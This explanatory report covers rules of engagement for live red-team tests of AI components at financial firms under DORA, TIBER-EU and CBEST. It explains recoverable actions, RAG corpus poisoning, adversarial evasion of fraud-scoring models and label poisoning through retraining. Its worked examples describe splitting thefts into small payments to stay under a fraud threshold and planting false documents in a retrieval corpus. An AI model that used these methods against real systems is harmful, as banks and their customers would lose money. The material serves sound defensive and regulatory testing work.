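# Rules of engagement for live red-team tests of AI components: recoverable and non-recoverable attacks

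## Live red-team tests and the AI components they reach

A threat-led penetration test (TLPT) is an authorised attack on an organisation's live computer systems, carried out without its defenders' knowledge. Testers use intelligence about the criminals or state-backed hackers most likely to target the organisation to imitate their attacks. Financial authorities in Europe and the United Kingdom run formal TLPT programmes, and European Union law generally requires large banks and other important financial firms to undergo a test at least every three years.

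Live red-team tests now target systems with machine-learning components, such as models that score payments for fraud, assistants that answer questions from internal documents, and agents that carry out tasks. Every test has rules of engagement, the agreed terms that set its targets, allowed and forbidden actions, limits, stop conditions and contacts. Existing rules require testers to control what they change and restore it afterwards. This works fairly well for servers and user accounts but badly for some AI components, because people may act on a corrupted output before anyone repairs the system that produced it.

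### How a threat-led test differs from a penetration test

An ordinary penetration test looks for technical faults and bad configuration, often in a single system examined on its own. TIBER-EU (Threat Intelligence-Based Ethical Red Teaming) is the European Central Bank's framework for more ambitious tests. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) describes penetration tests as detailed and useful, but notes that they do not cover the full course of a targeted attack on a whole organisation, including its people, processes and technology.

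Suppose a penetration tester spends two weeks on a payment application and reports one unpatched software library. A red team with the same target might never touch that library. It might send a clerk a phishing email, use the clerk's account to search shared folders, find an administrator's password in a spreadsheet and use it to log in to the payment system. None of those weaknesses is in the payment application. The exercise also shows whether the organization's staff noticed the intrusion and how they responded.

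Secrecy protects that last measurement, because defenders who know of a test will probably be more alert than usual. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which contains the EU's detailed legal rules for these tests, gives this as the reason for keeping them covert. Testing on live systems also protects the measurement, because a replica has none of the real staff and seldom has the same monitoring, forgotten accounts and accumulated permissions. But live testing can cause accidents, and the European Commission lists denial of service, unexpected crashes, damage to critical systems, and the loss, modification or disclosure of data among the possibilities.

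### DORA, TIBER-EU and CBEST

The legal duty to test comes from the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which the European Union adopted in December 2022 and has applied since 17 January 2025. Article 25 includes penetration testing in a firm's ordinary testing programme, along with vulnerability scans and source-code reviews. Article 26 adds a threat-led test for firms that the authorities select based on factors such as their importance to the financial system and their technological risk. In this test, testers must work on the live production systems that support critical or important functions, meaning functions whose failure would materially harm the firm's finances, its services or its compliance with its licence terms.

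The ECB published TIBER-EU in May 2018, before DORA became law, and updated it in January 2025. EU legislators told the drafters of DORA's technical standards to follow it. According to the ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025), written for the large banks that the ECB supervises directly, DORA and its standards set out what a test must achieve, and TIBER-EU explains how. Only DORA and its standards bind a bank, and they take precedence over TIBER-EU.

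The United Kingdom has its own programme, CBEST, which the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority have used since 2014, according to the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*. Its design is much the same, but the team that manages the test is called the "control group" and the firm that carries it out is the "penetration testing service provider". The Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide* calls for testing on live production systems unless legal or ethical constraints prevent it, whereas Article 26 of DORA contains no such exception, a difference that matters for AI components. A firm with business in both the UK and the EU can propose a single cross-border exercise, but the authorities must agree to it and it must still meet CBEST's minimum criteria.

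### Who does what

The red team is the group of testers who carry out the attack. Banks classed as significant under EU rules must hire external testers. Other firms may use their own staff if the authority approves, but must bring in external testers every three tests. A threat intelligence provider, always external to the firm, researches who might attack it and how.

The blue team is the defenders, including those at the firm's suppliers, who do not know about the test. The control team is the small group of insiders who know about it. It assesses the risks, selects the testers, follows their progress and can halt the test at any time. Some of its members need to be at the top of the escalation chain for security alerts. If the blue team detects the red team, it will mistake the testers for real intruders, and the control team then has to keep the firm from alerting the police or an outside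 response team.

A test manager from the responsible authority oversees the test and validates key decisions, including the scope and the red team's plan. The test manager does not run the test, and the firm is responsible for the risks the test creates. The authority's leverage is the attestation, a certificate that allows other authorities to recognise the test. The authority can refuse to issue it if the firm breaks the mandatory requirements.

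### The phases of a TIBER-EU test

Preparation begins when the authority notifies the firm, and lasts at most six months. The firm sets up its control team, hires the providers and writes a scope document for its management body to approve. The document lists the critical functions, the systems that support them and at least one flag for each system. A flag is an agreed target whose capture shows that an attacker could have gone on to do harm. For a payment system, it might be a login that can release transfers, which the testers obtain but do not use.

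Threat intelligence takes about four to six weeks. The provider proposes scenarios, and the leader of the control team selects at least three. Together, the selected scenarios must cover attacks on service availability, data integrity and the confidentiality of information. The ECB allows one of them to be a "scenario-X", which can use methods that nobody has yet seen but that the provider expects in future. A test could therefore include a type of attack on an AI component even if there is no record of criminals using it.

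The red team then spends two to three weeks turning the scenarios into a test plan. The plan describes each expected attack path, the techniques that testers may and may not use, the timetable and the measures against accidents. The control team and the test manager must both approve the plan and any later changes.

Active testing follows and lasts at least 12 weeks. Article 11 of the European Commission's regulation makes that minimum binding so that testers have time for every stage of an attack: getting in, moving through the network, acting on the target and getting out again. Testers report to the control team and test manager at least weekly. If they get stuck, they may receive a "leg-up", such as a login or a fact about the internal network, which a real attacker could spend months obtaining. If the defenders uncover the test and it cannot continue any other way, the two sides may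 run a limited joint exercise, which still counts towards the 12 weeks.

Closure starts when the leader of the control team tells the blue team that a test took place. The red team delivers its report within four weeks and the blue team within ten. The two teams also replay the attack together within those ten weeks. The test has no pass or fail result, but once the test manager has assessed both reports, the firm has eight weeks to submit a summary and a plan for fixing what the testers found.

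A test that used the full six months of preparation and the shortest permitted active phase would take 62 to 65 weeks, not counting the test manager's assessment. CBEST is usually quicker. The Bank of England gives indicative times of 6 weeks for initiation, 10 for threat intelligence, 14 for penetration testing and 4 for closure, though in practice the average is 9 to 12 months. The 14 weeks include planning and review, so testers in Britain do not necessarily spend longer inside the systems than the EU minimum.

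### The AI components a tester may meet

An AI component may support a critical function directly, as a fraud model supports payments. Testers can also use a component that supports no critical function, such as an office assistant, to reach a system that does, because TIBER-EU lets them use a firm's entire infrastructure as an entry point or stepping stone.

Published results give little indication of how often this happens. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic*, which draws on 13 assessments, mentions the sector's growing reliance on AI, but its technical findings concern unpatched systems, weak passwords, poorly tuned monitoring, networks without internal barriers and staff who fall for phishing. None involves an AI component, perhaps because the testers had easier routes, because few scenarios targeted such components, or because details were lost when the regulators combined the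 results.

Four kinds of AI component differ in what they store and what their outputs trigger. A scoring model turns the facts of a case into a number. For example, a fraud model takes the amount of a payment, the hour, the age of the payee's account and the customer's habits, and produces a score between 0 and 1. A threshold then converts the score into an action, and a bank might hold every payment that scores above 0.9. Scoring a payment does not change the model, but it can stop or release real money.

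A retraining pipeline produces the next version of such a model. It gathers recent cases, labels them with the outcomes that investigators or customers reported, trains a new model on them, checks its accuracy and deploys it. Data that enters the pipeline during a test can therefore affect decisions after the test ends.

The AI assistants that many firms offer their staff usually rely on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system fetches documents for each question and a language model answers from them. The model needs these documents because its training seldom covers a firm's internal procedures. The store that holds them is called the retrieval corpus.

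An agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools. The model selects a tool, such as a database query or an email program. The surrounding software runs the tool and returns the result, and the model selects the next step. Many agents also have a memory, in which the software saves notes from one session and supplies them in later ones. An agent can therefore change its own future inputs and systems that belong to somebody else.

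### An invented bank

The running example is an invented bank with invented figures. Its RAG assistant answers 20,000 questions a day from employees and customers, using a corpus of 200,000 documents. The bank also has a payment-fraud model that it retrains every month. Over the minimum 12 weeks of active testing, the assistant would answer 1.68 million questions and the bank would retrain the fraud model two or three times.

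### One question through a RAG system

Suppose an employee of this bank asks the assistant how long a customer has to recall a transfer. Preparation for the answer began weeks earlier, when someone in the payments department saved a 12-page procedure on recalls to a shared folder.

A scheduled program, the ingestion job, picked up the document, extracted its text and cut it into chunks of perhaps a few hundred words, so that the system could fetch the one relevant passage instead of all 12 pages. The job also labelled each chunk with its source, its date and the groups of staff who may read it. An embedding model then converted each chunk into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Texts on similar subjects get similar lists. The embeddings went into an index, a database that finds similar lists quickly. At ten chunks a document, the bank's index would hold two million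 entries.

When the employee's question arrives, the system converts it with the same embedding model and looks for the closest entries in the index. A common measure of closeness between a question *q* and a chunk *d* is cosine similarity:

cos(*q*, *d*) = (*q* · *d*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*d*‖)

The value is 1 when the two lists, treated as arrows, point in the same direction, and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, with lists of two numbers, if the question is (0.6, 0.8), a chunk on recall deadlines at (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.96 and a chunk on card limits at (1, 0) scores 0.6, so the recall chunk ranks higher. The system retrieves the few best-scoring chunks, often after removing any the user is not allowed to see.

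Cosine similarity measures how similar a chunk's content is to the question, not whether the chunk is true or who wrote it. A large corpus doesn't protect the system, because one chunk very close to the question outranks two million that are further away. Poisoning, which means adding or altering data so that a system later behaves as an attacker wants, exploits both facts.

The software then combines the developers' standing instructions, the fetched chunks and the question into a prompt, which the language model receives as a single sequence of text. The model generates an answer, and the assistant displays it, usually with a link to the source document. The system may also save a copy of the answer.

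Embedding a question and ranking the chunks are calculations that do not have to save any data. Each of the other stages has a place where people or programs write data, and a tester who gains the same access can write there too.

| Where data can be written | Who or what normally writes there | How long a change lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Source documents | Employees, suppliers, automatic imports from email or websites | Until someone edits or deletes the document |
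| Chunks and their labels | The ingestion job | Until the job processes the document again |
| Index | The ingestion job, or anyone with write access to the database | Until someone deletes the entry or rebuilds the index |
| Question and earlier conversation | The user | Usually until the conversation ends, longer if the system keeps histories |
| Standing instructions in the prompt | Developers | Until the next change to the instructions |
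| Saved answers, logs and user ratings | The assistant's software and its users | Hours to years, depending on the retention settings |

The employee has told the customer the deadline, and deleting entries from any of these stores will not correct what the customer now believes.

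## Why testers' actions must be controlled and recoverable

A red team that attacks live systems will almost certainly change some of them, such as by installing tools, creating accounts or altering settings. European and British rules allow this if the firm keeps track of the changes, can undo them and can stop the test. The European Commission's regulation has no separate provisions for AI components, so the same wording has to cover both a server and a retrieval corpus.

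### What the rules require

Article 5 of that regulation requires the control team to assess, during preparation, what could go wrong on the live systems. At a minimum, the team must consider whether the testers could interrupt critical activities, corrupt data or affect third parties. It must consider the same risks from the blue team's actions, presumably because defenders who think they face a real intruder may disconnect a payment server or wipe a machine. It must also assess, as a separate risk, incomplete restoration of the affected systems.

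Article 7 adds duties. At the end of a test, the testers must remove backdoors and other malicious software, shut down the channels through which they sent commands, and securely delete the passwords and keys they captured. The article also forbids five activities:

- unauthorised destruction of equipment
- uncontrolled modification of information and ICT assets
- intentionally compromising the continuity of critical or important functions
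- unauthorised inclusion of out-of-scope systems
- unauthorised disclosure of test results

The bans on destruction and modification protect the firm's technology suppliers as well as the firm. The control team must ensure that the testers comply, and it keeps this duty when the firm hires an outside company. In exceptional circumstances, a firm may hire providers who lack some of the required experience, references or insurance if it reduces the resulting risks and records how it did so. This exception does not apply to the restoration requirement or the bans on the five forbidden activities.

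Under TIBER-EU, the ECB advises firms to examine the systems in scope before the test begins and make sure that backup and restoration capabilities are in place. During the test, the red team should work stage by stage and log all its actions.

All three sets of rules allow a test to be stopped before damage occurs, but the details differ slightly. Under the European Commission's regulation, the leader of the control team may suspend a test in exceptional circumstances that put data, assets or critical functions at risk, or that could disrupt other firms or the financial sector. TIBER-EU lets the control team order a temporary or complete halt at any time because of damage or potential damage to a system. The Bank of England's CBEST lets the control group order a temporary halt at any time, and disruption to an important business service is a sufficient reason.

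### Why regulators insist on control

A crash in a payment system, unlike one on a development server, can delay wages and rent, and other banks may be waiting for the same payments. Article 5 therefore requires the control team to consider effects on the financial sector and on financial stability, nationally and across the EU, and to review them throughout the test.

Third parties need protection because they have not agreed to the test and usually do not know about it. Suppose testers alter a payment file and the bank being tested sends it to another bank before anyone notices. The tested bank can restore its own copy but not the other bank's records, and by then the other bank may have credited the money to customers who have withdrawn it.

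Testers' actions must also be controlled because breaking into a computer system without the owner's permission is a crime in many countries. The Bank of England requires CBEST testers to make sure they have permission for the systems in scope, so that they do not breach the Computer Misuse Act, the main British law against hacking. The ECB notes that a firm's full consent reduces many of the legal concerns about a test, but still tells firms to get a thorough legal analysis.

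A bank can let testers attack its own servers, but it may need a cloud provider's agreement before they attack the provider's machines. The ECB therefore recommends that firms write a right to test into their contracts with technology suppliers. If an attack spreads to systems the testers had no permission to enter, the firm has a legal problem as well as a technical one. Article 7 requires testing providers to carry insurance that covers misconduct and negligence, but insurance cannot reverse the damage.

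Senior managers also need to understand what they are approving. The European Commission suggests that in some cases a firm's management body should approve the risk controls as well as the scope document. Managers can weigh the chance that one server will be down for two hours, but they cannot sensibly accept a change if nobody can tell them how far its effects will spread.

### Four conditions for a recoverable action

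The European Commission's regulation does not define a "controlled" change, and neither the regulation nor the two frameworks sets out a general test of whether a firm can recover from one. Their safeguards work only if four conditions hold:

1. The effects stay in scope.
2. The firm knows about every change.
3. The firm can restore a good earlier state.
4. A halt stops the harm.

The ban on attacking out-of-scope systems and the requirement to assess the risk to third parties both assume that testers can predict where the effects of their actions will spread. Scope has to cover people as well as machines. If a customer loses money or a partner firm acts on false data, the effect has gone beyond the systems that the bank agreed to expose.

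Restoring a system requires knowing what changed, which is one reason for the log. Without it, testers may forget about a backdoor and leave it in place. The firm also needs to know about indirect changes. For example, another program may read an altered record overnight and write a result based on it to a second database.

A backup helps only if the firm knows it was made before the tester's change and can restore it without losing legitimate work. A bank that restores Monday's database on Friday loses the real transactions made in between, unless it can replay them from a separate record.

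Halting a test stops the harm only if the harm depends on the testers continuing. When a tester types each command by hand, stopping the tester stops the attack. But if the testers have released a program that runs by itself, or changed information that other people use, the harm may continue after they stop.

A test action is recoverable if the firm can find and undo its changes within an agreed time, leaving no lasting consequence. A lasting consequence is an effect on people, decisions or outside parties that remains after the firm has restored the system. The time limit matters because a fault in a payment system that takes a month to repair will have caused harm by the time it is fixed.

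### A test implant on a server

Most conventional intrusions come close to meeting all four conditions. For example, testers might take over a server and install an implant, a small program that contacts a computer they control and waits for commands. Article 7 requires "scope and date kill switches", which can be checks that stop the implant from running on a machine outside the agreed list or after an agreed date.

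| Condition | How the implant meets it | A conventional attack that would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Effects stay in scope | The implant refuses to run on any computer outside the agreed list | A worm, which copies itself between machines, reaches a supplier's network |
| The firm knows about every change | Testers log the implant's location, the time and the account they used | A tool alters settings on hundreds of machines without recording the old values |
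| The firm can restore a good earlier state | Staff delete the file and the setting that restarts it, or rebuild the server | Testers overwrite records that have no backup |
| A halt stops the harm | Testers stop sending commands and the implant sits idle | A program that is already deleting files continues after the testers disconnect |

If the bank backs up the server during the test, the backup will contain the implant, and restoring from it a year later would bring the implant back. Article 7 therefore requires procedures for future restorations from backups that may contain test tools. An implant with a working date limit would do nothing if it were restored after that date.

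The ECB's advice on timing also suits an idle implant. It recommends that restoration ideally not happen before the replay and the joint exercise that follows, which may be up to ten weeks after active testing ends. Waiting lets the blue team study the testers' tools in place. The same delay could be harmful if the testers had left a false document in a live retrieval corpus. The invented bank's assistant would answer 1.4 million questions in ten weeks. Only some would concern the document's subject, but the bank would have no good reason to let the assistant keep using the document.

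Conventional tests also have some lasting effects on people. An employee who typed a password into a fake login page may feel humiliated and become suspicious of genuine messages from colleagues. The rules allow social engineering (manipulating staff) within ethical limits that the red team's plan must state. In practice, regulators therefore tolerate small, foreseeable effects on employees, and the four conditions are best used to judge how large an effect could become and whether it could reach people outside the firm.

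### How testers handle destructive attacks

A test must include scenarios involving loss of service and data corruption, but the testers may not intentionally interrupt a critical function or make uncontrolled changes. They use flags to investigate such attacks without carrying them out. For each flag, the scope document states whether the target is a system's confidentiality, integrity, authenticity or availability. The testers then try to reach a position from which they could compromise that property.

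Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment for the key. A criminal group might steal an administrator's account, find the backups, gain the ability to delete them, and then use the company's own software-distribution system to send the encryption program to every computer. A red team can follow the same route but stop before deleting any backups or encrypting any live files. It might prove its access by using the distribution system to send a harmless text file to one agreed machine.

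A test of payment fraud works in a similar way. The testers might obtain one login that can create a transfer and another that can approve it, and record evidence that both work. They would stop before any money moved, because the evidence shows that they defeated the access controls and the bank already knows what its payment system does with an approved transfer.

The Bank of England allows a control group to let testers stop once they are in a position to launch a destructive attack, but acknowledges that this does not have the same impact as a full test. A bank cannot learn from a ransomware flag how long it would take to rebuild 5,000 encrypted computers, or whether staff could continue to serve customers by hand. The Bank of England suggests that firms explore such scenarios outside CBEST. It also asks testers to say at the review what they think they could have achieved with more time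 and resources.

A flag is stronger evidence when people understand the step that the testers left out. If that step is encrypting files, its effect is well known, because encrypted files are unreadable without the key. With an AI component, the missing step may be the most uncertain part of the attack. A tester who can add a document to a corpus has not yet shown that the assistant would retrieve it, that the language model would repeat its false claim, or that an employee would act on the answer.

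### Whether the regulation forbids every change

The wording of Article 7 does not support reading it as a ban on all changes to live data. The article forbids "uncontrolled modification", and elsewhere requires testers to remove backdoors and malware, which would make little sense if they could not install any. Article 5 treats data corruption as a risk for the control team to assess and manage. The required data-integrity scenario also suggests that the drafters expected testers to approach systems where they could make changes.

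The rules forbid destroying equipment, bringing an out-of-scope system into the test and disclosing results only when these acts are "unauthorised", so the right approval can make them permissible. The ban on modification depends instead on whether the change is controlled. A manager can authorise a change without having any means of controlling it, so approval alone would not satisfy the text. The ban on compromising critical functions applies to intentional acts and contains no exception for approved ones.

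A firm that fails to remove every trace of a test has not necessarily broken Article 7, because the regulation treats incomplete restoration as a risk to manage and does not list it among the forbidden activities. A stricter approach still has some support, because the regulation does not define "uncontrolled" and a supervisor could reasonably take it to include any change whose later effects the firm cannot trace.

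The most plausible reading is that testers may change live information if they can limit, record and undo both the change and its effects. Adding one harmless, clearly labelled document to a corpus could qualify. Planting a false instruction about transfer limits would be much harder to defend, even with the board's approval, because the bank could not control what employees did after reading it. Since the authority has to approve the red team's plan, the control team can settle doubtful cases with the test manager before testing begins.

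### Reversible attacks in military research

Military researchers have also considered how to design reversible attacks. In *Towards Reversible Cyberattacks*, a paper from the US Naval Postgraduate School, Rowe (2010) argued that such attacks could make cyberwarfare less harmful to civilians and its damage cheaper to repair. The paper described four techniques: encrypting the victim's data and later decrypting it, scrambling programs according to a recorded plan, intercepting data and storing it for later return, and displaying false error messages and eventually revealing the deception.

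Scrambling shows what exact reversal requires. In one of Rowe's examples, the attacker swaps two blocks of a program (*f*), adds 13 to every byte (*g*) and attaches two extra bytes to the end (*h*). A byte is a number from 0 to 255, and the addition wraps round to 0 after 255. To restore the program, the attacker reverses each step, starting with the last:

(*h* ∘ *g* ∘ *f*)⁻¹ = *f*⁻¹ ∘ *g*⁻¹ ∘ *h*⁻¹

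To undo the attack, the attacker removes the extra bytes, subtracts 13 from the rest (modulo 256) and swaps the blocks back. A byte of 250 becomes 7 during the attack and returns to 250 afterwards. The attack is reversible because each step turns different inputs into different outputs. Replacing every byte with zero would erase those differences, and only a backup could recover the original.

These calculations restore only stored data. Rowe gives the example of a patient who dies because an attack delays the computer that controls a respirator. Attacks that flooded Georgian websites with traffic during the country's 2008 war with Russia were fairly easy to repair, but some of the damage was permanent because people lost opportunities while the sites were down. Deception can also leave victims distrustful of their computers for a long time.

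An attack may not stop immediately either. Rowe thought that the attacks on Georgia would probably have continued for some time even if the country had surrendered, because the organisers had coordinated them mainly in advance. Attacks can also become harder to reverse over time. For instance, a victim may load the wrong backup and leave the system in a state that no longer matches the attacker's recorded steps. A blue team could cause the same problem by trying to repair a red team's changes.

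Rowe considers a military attacker who wants to be able to repair the damage easily while the victim cannot. A bank being tested, however, needs to be able to recover without the testers, in case they make a mistake or become unavailable. Rowe suggested that a neutral third party could hold the key to encrypted data. A control team could similarly keep its own copy of the testers' logs and removal instructions.

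Interest in reversibility also has a legal side. In C4ISRNET's *Why reversible cyberattacks could become standard in digital warfare* (2018), the cyber-conflict researcher Max Smeets observed that states have more options for using an attack if they can reverse its collateral damage. Rowe recognised that reversibility might encourage attacks. Control teams face a milder temptation to approve a risky action because someone has described it as reversible. A successful trial restoration would be better evidence of reversibility than that description.

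### Article 60 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act addresses reversibility from the perspective of the people an AI system affects. Article 60 sets conditions for testing high-risk AI systems in the real world before they go on sale or into service. One condition is that the system's predictions, recommendations or decisions "can be effectively reversed and disregarded", as reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 60*.

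This condition applies to the system's outputs, whereas the restoration duties for threat-led tests apply mainly to computers, credentials and data. For example, when a model recommends refusing a loan, the bank can disregard the recommendation if an employee sees it before the refusal goes out. Afterwards, the bank may be able to reverse the decision by offering the loan, but not if the customer has already lost the house the loan was for. Restoring the model to an earlier version would not help in either case.

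The two regimes also treat consent differently. Article 60 lets people who take part in a test withdraw at any time without giving a reason, and ask for their personal data to be deleted. Withdrawal does not affect what the testers have already done. In a threat-led test, the firm's management gives consent and secrecy is essential, so customers cannot refuse or withdraw. That is a strong reason to keep the effects of the test away from them.

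The European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI amended Article 60 in July 2026. The article had covered the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and it now also covers AI systems that fall under the product laws in Section A of Annex I. The amendment kept the condition on reversing outputs. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up version of the Act, sets out the general exemption for pre-market research and testing, which does not cover real-world testing.

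According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent online guide, the amendment has been in force since 27 July 2026. It postponed the obligations on high-risk systems by 16 months for Annex III uses and by 12 months for Annex I products. Article 60 of the Act was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, and a firm that intends to rely on it should check whether that date still stands.

A new Article 60a allows EU countries to permit real-world tests of AI in products under Section B of Annex I, which includes vehicles and aircraft. Their national rules must incorporate several of Article 60's conditions, but not the requirement that someone can reverse and disregard the AI's outputs. The recital that introduces the article gives no reason for this, but it may be because nobody can reverse a steering or braking decision once a vehicle has acted on it. Countries must still ensure a high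 level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights.

Article 60 covers testing by providers before a system enters service, so it does not govern a threat-led test of an AI component that a bank already uses. A control team reviewing a proposed attack can still apply the article's condition by asking who would see each output, how soon someone would act on it, and whether anyone could intervene first.

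## Adversarial inputs to models that make real decisions

A tester can attack a scoring model without breaking into any system by sending it an input that it will score wrongly. The attack does not alter the model, so the difficulty of recovery depends on what other programs and people do with the score.

### What counts as an adversarial input

Let *f* be a model together with its threshold, so that *f*(*x*) is its decision on an input *x*, and suppose that decision is correct. Let *A*(*x*) be the permitted changes, meaning all the inputs an attacker could send in place of *x* without changing the true answer. An input *x*′ is adversarial if

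*x*′ ∈ *A*(*x*) and *f*(*x*′) ≠ *f*(*x*)

For example, suppose a thief tries to empty a customer's account at 3 a.m. The bank's fraud model scores the payment at 0.94, and the bank holds it because the score is above 0.9. If the thief makes the same payment at 3 p.m. and it scores 0.85, the bank releases it. The second payment is an adversarial input because it is still a theft.

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls this kind of attack evasion. In its definition, the altered input stays similar to the original but produces the prediction that the attacker wants. Many attack programs look for the smallest change that works. Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Meets Wall Street*, a survey of attacks on financial AI, write the search as

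minimise ‖*δ*‖ subject to *C*(*x* + *δ*) = *t* and *x* + *δ* ∈ *X*

Here *δ* is the change, ‖*δ*‖ is its size, *C* is the model's decision rule, *t* is the decision the attacker wants and *X* is the set of valid inputs. The hard part is choosing how to measure size and which inputs to count as valid, and both choices depend on the kind of data.

### Why the limits differ for images, text and payments

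An image is a grid of numbers, and changing each number slightly usually doesn't visibly change the picture. Researchers therefore often cap the change to any one pixel. With a cap of 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, a grey pixel of 120 could become anything from 112 to 128. Because the values are nearly continuous, an attack program can calculate whether to raise or lower each one.

Text can't be changed in such small steps, since nothing lies halfway between "refund" and "transfer". A limit on changes to text might cap the number of words changed or require the meaning to stay the same. Someone attacking a chatbot may face no similarity limit, because they can write whatever message works.

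A payment or loan record has fields with fixed meanings and relationships. Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *FraudBench*, tested fraud and credit models under such rules. An amount must be positive, and a card cannot be partly Visa and partly Mastercard. In their loan data, the monthly instalment must also follow from the loan amount *L*, the monthly interest rate *r* and the number of months *t*:

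instalment = *L* · *r*(1 + *r*)ᵗ / ((1 + *r*)ᵗ − 1)

A loan of €10,000 over 36 months at 1% interest a month has a monthly instalment of €332.14. An attacker who lowers the amount to €9,500 must also lower the instalment to €315.54, or a simple check could reject the record before it reaches the model. Borrowers can misstate their income, but they cannot edit the credit bureau's file on them.

These rules greatly affect how vulnerable a model appears. When FraudBench attacked a loan model without any rules and then discarded the invalid records, an average of only 3.7 successful attacks remained. When its program obeyed the rules at every step and changed only the fields a borrower could influence, it found an average of 2,832.3. A red team that uses an image-style attack on payment records could therefore mistake a weak model for a strong one.

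Limiting attackers to realistic changes can also help the defender. On a set of online payments, the program found an average of 93.7 valid attacks when it could change any field, but only 4.3 when limited to fields a customer could change. The model relied mainly on information that customers could not control.

Some attacks don't involve changing an existing record. *FRAUD-RLA* (2025), a paper on attacks against card-fraud detection, points out that a card thief has no original payment to modify and can choose the details of a payment freely. In that case *A*(*x*) is the set of valid payments that would get the thief the money.

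### What a query leaves behind

Calculating a score does not change the scoring model, so a test query leaves nothing to clean up if nobody saves the input or uses the score. An implant, by contrast, leaves a file on a server that someone has to delete.

In production, though, somebody nearly always uses the score. An attack most directly has a lasting consequence when the organisation carries out the model's decision. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems that MITRE still updates, describes how a man deceived the identity-checking company ID.me, whose software compared a photo on an identity document with a selfie. He put photos of himself in wigs on forged driving licences, then wore the same wig for each selfie. Using the stolen identities, he filed at least 180 false unemployment claims in California in 2020 and 2021. He withdrew at least $3.4 million in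 benefits from cash machines, and correcting the software's decisions afterwards would not have returned the money.

An attack can also harm people who had no part in it. Microsoft's guidance on rating flaws in AI systems gives the example of trolls who use certain words so that a moderation system bans those words. The system then blocks legitimate users whose names match a banned word.

Test inputs can also cause harm later, because many systems log their inputs and a retraining pipeline may use the log as a record of normal behaviour. The tester could then poison the training data without intending to.

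Repeated queries can also put load on a service that other people are using. NIST describes energy-latency attacks, which aim to make a model slow or expensive to run and require only the ability to query it. Ordinary evasion can have a similar side effect, because an attacker who cannot see inside a model has to send many queries and learn from the answers. The survey by Zeng and colleagues describes a method that cut the number of queries by about 75% by concentrating on the most useful fields. With that reduction, an attack that needed 1,000 queries for each of 50 payments would still need about 12,500 in total. Stopping the test ends the load but does not undo any payment deadlines missed because of it.

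For card fraud, *FRAUD-RLA* treats each of these queries as an attempted attack. To find out how a live payment model would handle a payment, a tester has to submit one, unless the bank provides a separate way to obtain scores.

The last route is through knowledge of the attack. After the test, the testers and the readers of their report know an input that defeats the model, and the bank may have no quick way to stop that input from working.

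### Fifty test payments

Suppose the invented bank wants to know whether thieves could get past its fraud model. The control team sets up test accounts for the victims and the thieves. The testers start from a plan for five thefts of €4,000, each at 3 a.m. to an account opened the day before. The model would score each of these at 0.96. The testers instead split each theft into ten payments of €400 and send them in the afternoon to accounts that are five weeks old. The model scores all 50 payments below 0.9, and the bank releases €20,000.

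The bank then reverses the ledger entries, which restores every balance. Because both sets of accounts are at the same bank and belong to the test, no customer or other bank has lost money. But the reversal does not remove the payments from the bank's data.

| What the payments affect | After the ledger reversal | Further repair |
|---|---|---|
| Account balances | Correct | None |
| Training labels | 50 false "legitimate" labels remain | Exclude the payments before retraining, or retrain without them |
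| Payment histories that the model uses to judge what is normal | The payments remain, and the reversals may appear as 50 more | Recalculate the histories without either set |
| Real payments scored by a model trained on the false labels | Decisions stand | Score them again and contact customers whose decisions would differ |

The false labels arise without anyone making a mistake. The pipeline relies on reported outcomes, and customers don't report the test payments, because they lost nothing. The pipeline therefore records 50 imitation thefts as legitimate. With monthly retraining, this could happen before the test ends.

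How much the labels matter depends on what they are compared with. If the next training set has 1 million labelled payments, the false labels make up

50 / 1,000,000 = 0.005%

Fraud labels are much scarcer. One of the public datasets in FraudBench has 284,807 card transactions, of which 0.17% are fraudulent. At that rate, the bank's million payments would include 1,700 frauds, and the 50 false labels would equal 2.9% of that number. Their share could be larger among payments of the same type. If only 200 genuine payments in the set closely resemble the crafted ones, the test supplied 50 of the 250 similar payments, or 20%.

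Kure and colleagues, whose work is covered in the survey by Zeng and colleagues, randomly flipped 5% of the labels in a set of insurance claims, and the share of frauds that the model caught fell from 88% to 47%. Five percent of a million labels is 50,000, a thousand times as many as the 50 in the bank's test, so those 50 would probably do no visible damage to the model's overall accuracy. They might still train the model to accept the pattern that the testers had just used to beat it, and the overall accuracy figure would be unlikely to reveal that.

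The easiest repair is to give the pipeline a list of the 50 payment numbers, and their reversals, to exclude from its next run. If the bank does this a month late, it can still train a replacement model without them, but the faulty model will already have made decisions on a month of real payments.

### Weaknesses without a patch

Many weaknesses in AI models lack the kind of small repair that often fixes a software flaw, such as an extra check on the length of an input. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, has issued a vulnerability note for a whole method of building models. The centre attributes the flaw to the algorithm and concludes that a model trained in the standard way "can always be fooled or manipulated" by an adversary who can interact with it.

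Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) note in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, their paper on red teaming, that researchers had studied adversarial images for more than a decade with little progress on making classifiers resist them. NIST adds that the widely used learning algorithms have no security proofs like those that support some cryptography. Developers adopt defences because they seem to work, and a new attack may defeat them.

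Conventional security has a few problems like this. Sinha and colleagues cite Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors, and the Border Gateway Protocol, an insecure system for directing internet traffic that is too entrenched to replace. Engineers block the attacks they know about, make others harder to carry out, and add more layers of protection.

Adversarial training, which adds attack examples to the training data, may protect a bank's fraud model better than "unpatchable" suggests. In the FraudBench experiments, Zeng and colleagues measured how well models ranked bad cases above good ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect. An attack cut a loan model's score from 0.308 to 0.105, and adversarial training raised the score under attack to 0.316. However, the training examples came from the same attack program as the test, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would cope with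 an attacker who used a different method. A simpler defence, which pulled extreme values back into the normal range, left the score at 0.105.

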